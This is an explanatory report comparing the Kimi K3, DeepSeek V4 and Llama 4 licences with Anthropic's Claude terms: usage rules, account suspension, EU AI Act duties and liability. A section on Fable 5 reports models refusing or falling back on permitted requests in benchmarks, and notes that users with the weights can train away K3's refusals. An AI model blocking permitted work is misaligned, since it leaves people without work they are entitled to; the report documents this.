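### What the K3 licence allows

Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, copy, change, share and sell the model free of charge, as long as they obey the law and keep the copyright notice on copies. It has no list of banned uses. Two conditions apply to businesses.

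The first condition concerns companies that sell access to models in a way that lets customers control the inputs, settings or training data, as an API does. If a company or any of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The revenue doesn't have to come from K3, or even from AI. Read literally, the condition means a large cloud company would need an agreement even to build K3 into its office software.

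Under the second condition, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Far fewer companies will reach this threshold, because the $20 million is one product's monthly revenue, while the first condition applies the same limit to a whole group's annual revenue.

Neither condition applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or a host Moonshot has certified. A company that only builds K3 into features of its own product doesn't count as selling access, nor does a service such as OpenRouter that relays requests to other hosts.

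The licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, added only the display rule to a standard open source licence. The new condition lets Moonshot charge large hosts for part of the development cost that they would otherwise avoid. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it, which may well be what Moonshot intended.

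### A hobbyist, a hospital and a cloud company

A hobbyist can rent chips and train K3 to write better stories without asking permission. If they put the new version online, they must include the copyright notice. They can also charge others for access without an agreement until revenue passes $20 million.

A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers to summarise records for its doctors is also exempt, because this is internal use. Letters that K3 writes to patients would probably fall outside the exemption, which covers only uses that keep the model's output from third parties. The hospital still wouldn't need an agreement, because it isn't selling access to a model, but it might have to display "Kimi K3" if it earns more than $20 million a month and its care counts as a commercial service. Moonshot probably didn't have hospitals in mind, and a cautious one could ask for written confirmation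 or use a certified host.

A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue can sell access to K3 without an agreement. It needs one once it grows past the threshold or a larger group buys it. Amazon or Google would need one from the start. Neither condition affects customers of a certified host, but a customer of an uncertified host may have to display the name if its own product is large enough.

### DeepSeek's and Meta's licences

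DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, a standard open source licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Any host can sell access to V4 without paying DeepSeek or asking its permission. DeepSeek originally released V3's weights under a stricter licence with a list of banned uses, including military ones, but moved to MIT in 2025.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, is the most restrictive of the three in most respects.

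| | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Groups that sell access to models and have more than $20m in revenue over 12 months | Companies with more than 700m monthly users when Meta released the model |
| Displaying the name | Not required | Very large products only | Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it |
| Banned uses | Only what the law bans | Only what the law bans | A list in a separate policy |
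| Regional limits | None | None | No licence for people or companies based in the EU |

Meta's threshold affects only a handful of companies. It depends on their size at a fixed date, so it doesn't apply to a company that grows later. Moonshot's threshold applies to any 12-month period, including future ones. The EU exclusion covers Llama 4 because the model can process images, but Europeans may still use products that others built with it. Of the three models, only V4 has an open source licence, because the other two licences restrict who may use the model or for what.

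### What Claude's users may not do

Individuals who use Claude accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and businesses accept its *Commercial Terms*. Both must also follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, even if they reach Claude through another company's cloud. Other providers have similar documents, but *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) found that the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI vary substantially in strictness.

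The policy bans 15 groups of uses. Many cover crimes or serious dangers, such as malware, fraud, weapons and child abuse. Others cover things that are legal in many places, such as erotic chats, software that infers people's emotions for advertising, and "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Claude. A person who runs K3 at home may do any of these if local law permits.

The policy allows customers to use Claude in 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, but sets conditions. A qualified person with the authority to change Claude's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. A hospital that used Claude to decide which patients to see first would need a clinician to check each recommendation, and would have to tell the patients that AI was involved. If the hospital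 used K3, it would have no such duties to Moonshot, though medical law might require much the same.

Anthropic can change these rules. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports two larger changes: Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on targeting voters with personalised messages and added a ban on networks of fake websites meant to influence search engines and AI answers. Consumers who keep using Claude after Anthropic changes its terms accept the new version. The K3 licence has no clause that lets Moonshot change the conditions for copies people already have, although Moonshot can choose a different licence for its next model.

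Anthropic can also make exceptions. It may agree on different restrictions with some government customers, and security researchers and biologists can apply for looser safeguards. Everyone else has to accept the standard terms or use another company's model.

### Who owns the answers

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, users keep their rights in what they type. If they follow the terms, Anthropic also transfers to them its rights, "if any", in Claude's answers. Those rights may not exist for text that a model wrote entirely by itself, because copyright in the United States protects only work with a human author.

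Users can own an answer and still face limits on how they use it. Anthropic bans customers from training an AI model on Claude's output without permission, and its consumer terms also ban using Claude to develop competing products. These rules protect Anthropic against distillation. A company can publish a manual that Claude wrote, for example, but it can't use the manual to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B without Anthropic's permission.

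What users may do with K3 depends partly on where they get it. The K3 licence lets anyone train a rival model on K3's answers, but a host can forbid this. Databricks, which sells data and AI services in the cloud, bans its customers from using Kimi models or their output to build anything that competes with those models. People who download the weights from Moonshot don't have to agree to that ban. People who use Moonshot's own app accept separate terms, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026).

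### Who can get an account and keep it

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and some other places. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, it also refuses to serve any company more than 50% owned by companies based in those places, wherever that company operates. The Singapore branch of a Chinese company therefore can't use Claude, but it can download K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

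SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes an identity check that Anthropic introduced on July 8. The company may ask for a selfie and a scan of a passport or driving licence, which an outside firm called Persona processes. Anthropic said the check applied to a small number of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. For someone flagged by mistake, this is better than losing the account, but appealing means handing over more personal data.

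Rijo points out that the November policy also lets Anthropic restrict a customer if it suspects a violation, whereas under the old wording it had to learn of one. The new wording adds a warning as a milder response. Under the consumer terms, Anthropic can suspend an account without notice if it believes the user has broken the rules. It gives no refund if it closes a subscriber's account for a violation, but if it ends a subscription bought on its website for another reason, it refunds the unused part.

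Businesses face similar risks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend a business customer for breaking the rules, or if the law would make serving that customer materially more expensive or impossible. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

### How Fable 5 hands over requests

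Most enforcement is much milder than a suspension. For example, a fallback passes a risky Fable 5 request to an older model. Moonshot recorded fallbacks and refusals when it compared K3 with its rivals, so K3's model card gives a rough idea of how often these happen.

On Moonshot AI's own programming test, which includes some hacking and safety tasks, Fable 5 fell back on 13 of 80 tasks and refused one. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten and GPT-5.5 refused three. Moonshot AI lists no refusals for K3. The official leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam marks 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded. Fable 5 scored 25.7 and K3 scored 28.3, but Fable 5 also ran below its maximum effort, so the downgrades may explain only part of the gap.

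These numbers come from tests that a competitor selected, and hacking tasks are much rarer in ordinary office work. But they do show that safeguards can affect people who have done nothing wrong. Under the usage policy, a blocked answer doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules. Claude's users are therefore limited by both the written rules and automatic filters that also stop some permitted requests. A fallback doesn't always ruin the result, since Fable 5 still beat K3 on the programming test by 76.9 to 72.9.

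K3 has no separate filter unless its host adds one. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people with the weights can train it not to.

### Closing an account and suing over a licence

Anthropic can detect a violation because requests pass through its servers, and it can close the account within minutes, which can stop an attack under way. But Anthropic alone decides whether a user broke the rules, and a user who disagrees must first appeal to Anthropic. Consumers who go to court must normally do so in San Francisco. They also agree that certain violations would cause Anthropic irreparable harm, which makes it easier for Anthropic to get a court order against them.

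Fast enforcement doesn't stop everyone. Anthropic says MiniMax collected millions of Claude's answers even though Anthropic's terms already banned competitors from training on them. A banned user can also open a new account with different details, although the policy forbids it.

Moonshot can't see what people do with copies of K3 on their own machines. To enforce its licence, it would have to find out that a company was using the model, show that the company had passed one of the thresholds, and persuade a court to act, possibly in another country. Even finding out is hard when a company renames the model, as with Cursor's Composer 2, which was found to contain Kimi. The K3 licence also doesn't specify which country's law or courts apply.

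Licences like Kimi K3's rely largely on copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because an automatic process sets their values rather than a human author. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract generally binds only those who accepted its terms. Someone who received the weights from a third party could argue that they never accepted them.

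Moonshot's conditions are fairly practical to enforce, because they mostly affect companies that are easy to find. A host has to advertise K3 to sell it, and a product with 100 million users attracts attention. Large companies also tend to avoid legal risks. Hosts want Moonshot's certification and early access to its next model, and Moonshot can withhold both without going to court. Meta's list of banned uses for Llama is much harder to enforce, because a criminal running the model at home has little reason to obey it and Meta has no way to detect the violation.

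### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Some duties come from the law and apply whatever the licence or contract says. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for general-purpose models, including large language models, fall on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the model. Providers have to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

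These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Someone who changes a model can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the provider has to document its own training and data but not the original developer's.

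Most fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. Suppose Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-27B on 30 trillion tokens. A user would have to train the whole model on about 10 trillion more to reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would use a hundred-thousandth of that. But Cursor says it spent about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into its Kimi base, which would put it far above the threshold.

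A user often can't know how much compute the original model took, and fixed thresholds then apply, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model in the most powerful class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3×10²⁴. At the earlier training example's $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, this would cost about $5.3 million. For smaller general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about $53,000 on the same assumptions. A well-funded start-up could exceed this lower threshold by accident if the original developer doesn't publish its training compute.

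The EU AI Act exempts open source models from some documentation duties, unless they are in the most powerful class. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as open source if it sets thresholds based on the number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, so K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption.

People who build products on a model have duties even if they never change its weights. Since August 2026, EU law has generally required chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine. Anthropic's usage policy has the same rule, so a company in the EU that moves from Claude to a downloaded model must still follow it. Other duties can take more work without a host's help. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* explains that future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. A company that offers Europeans a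 writing tool based on downloaded weights may have to set up such marking itself.

### Who answers for harm

The company that deploys a model is usually the first to be held responsible for harm the model causes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It would have made no difference to the passenger whether the chatbot ran on the airline's servers or someone else's.

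Liability terms can matter to a company, which may want its supplier to cover losses the model causes. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude nearly all liability and cap the rest at the greater of $100 or the past six months' fees. If a self-employed accountant pays $20 a month for Claude and its wrong tax advice costs a client $50,000, the accountant could recover at most $120 from Anthropic. The accountant might also have to pay Anthropic's legal costs if the client sued Anthropic. The cap doesn't limit the client's claim against the accountant, because the client never accepted these terms.

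A clause quoted by ConductAtlas likewise requires business customers to defend Anthropic against claims over the data they provide or their violations of the usage policy. In return, Anthropic has promised since 2024 to defend paying business customers if someone sues them for copyright infringement over their permitted use of Claude. This protection can be worth a lot to a publisher or software company, and Moonshot offers K3 users nothing like it. The K3 licence provides the model and its output "as is" and excludes all liability.

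| Access mode | Whom the user can ask to cover a loss caused by the model | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and hosted | The maker, or the cloud company that sold the access | A cap in the contract, and for some business customers a copyright defence |
| Open-weight on someone else's service | The host | Whatever the host's contract offers |
| Open-weight on servers the user controls | Normally nobody, though the owner of rented servers may answer for hardware faults | Nothing for the model itself |
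| Open-weight on a personal device | Normally nobody | Nothing for the model itself |

Consumer law in many countries overrides some contractual exclusions of liability, as Anthropic acknowledges in its terms. New EU rules treat software as a product if it is placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Anyone injured by defective software can then claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, regardless of the contract. The rules also cover property damage and the loss of personal data, but not a company's business losses.

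Free and open source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including the free software. Moonshot gives K3's weights away but sells access to the same model, so a court might treat even the free copies as part of its commercial activity. An injured European would still find it easier to sue the local company that sold the product than a developer in Beijing.
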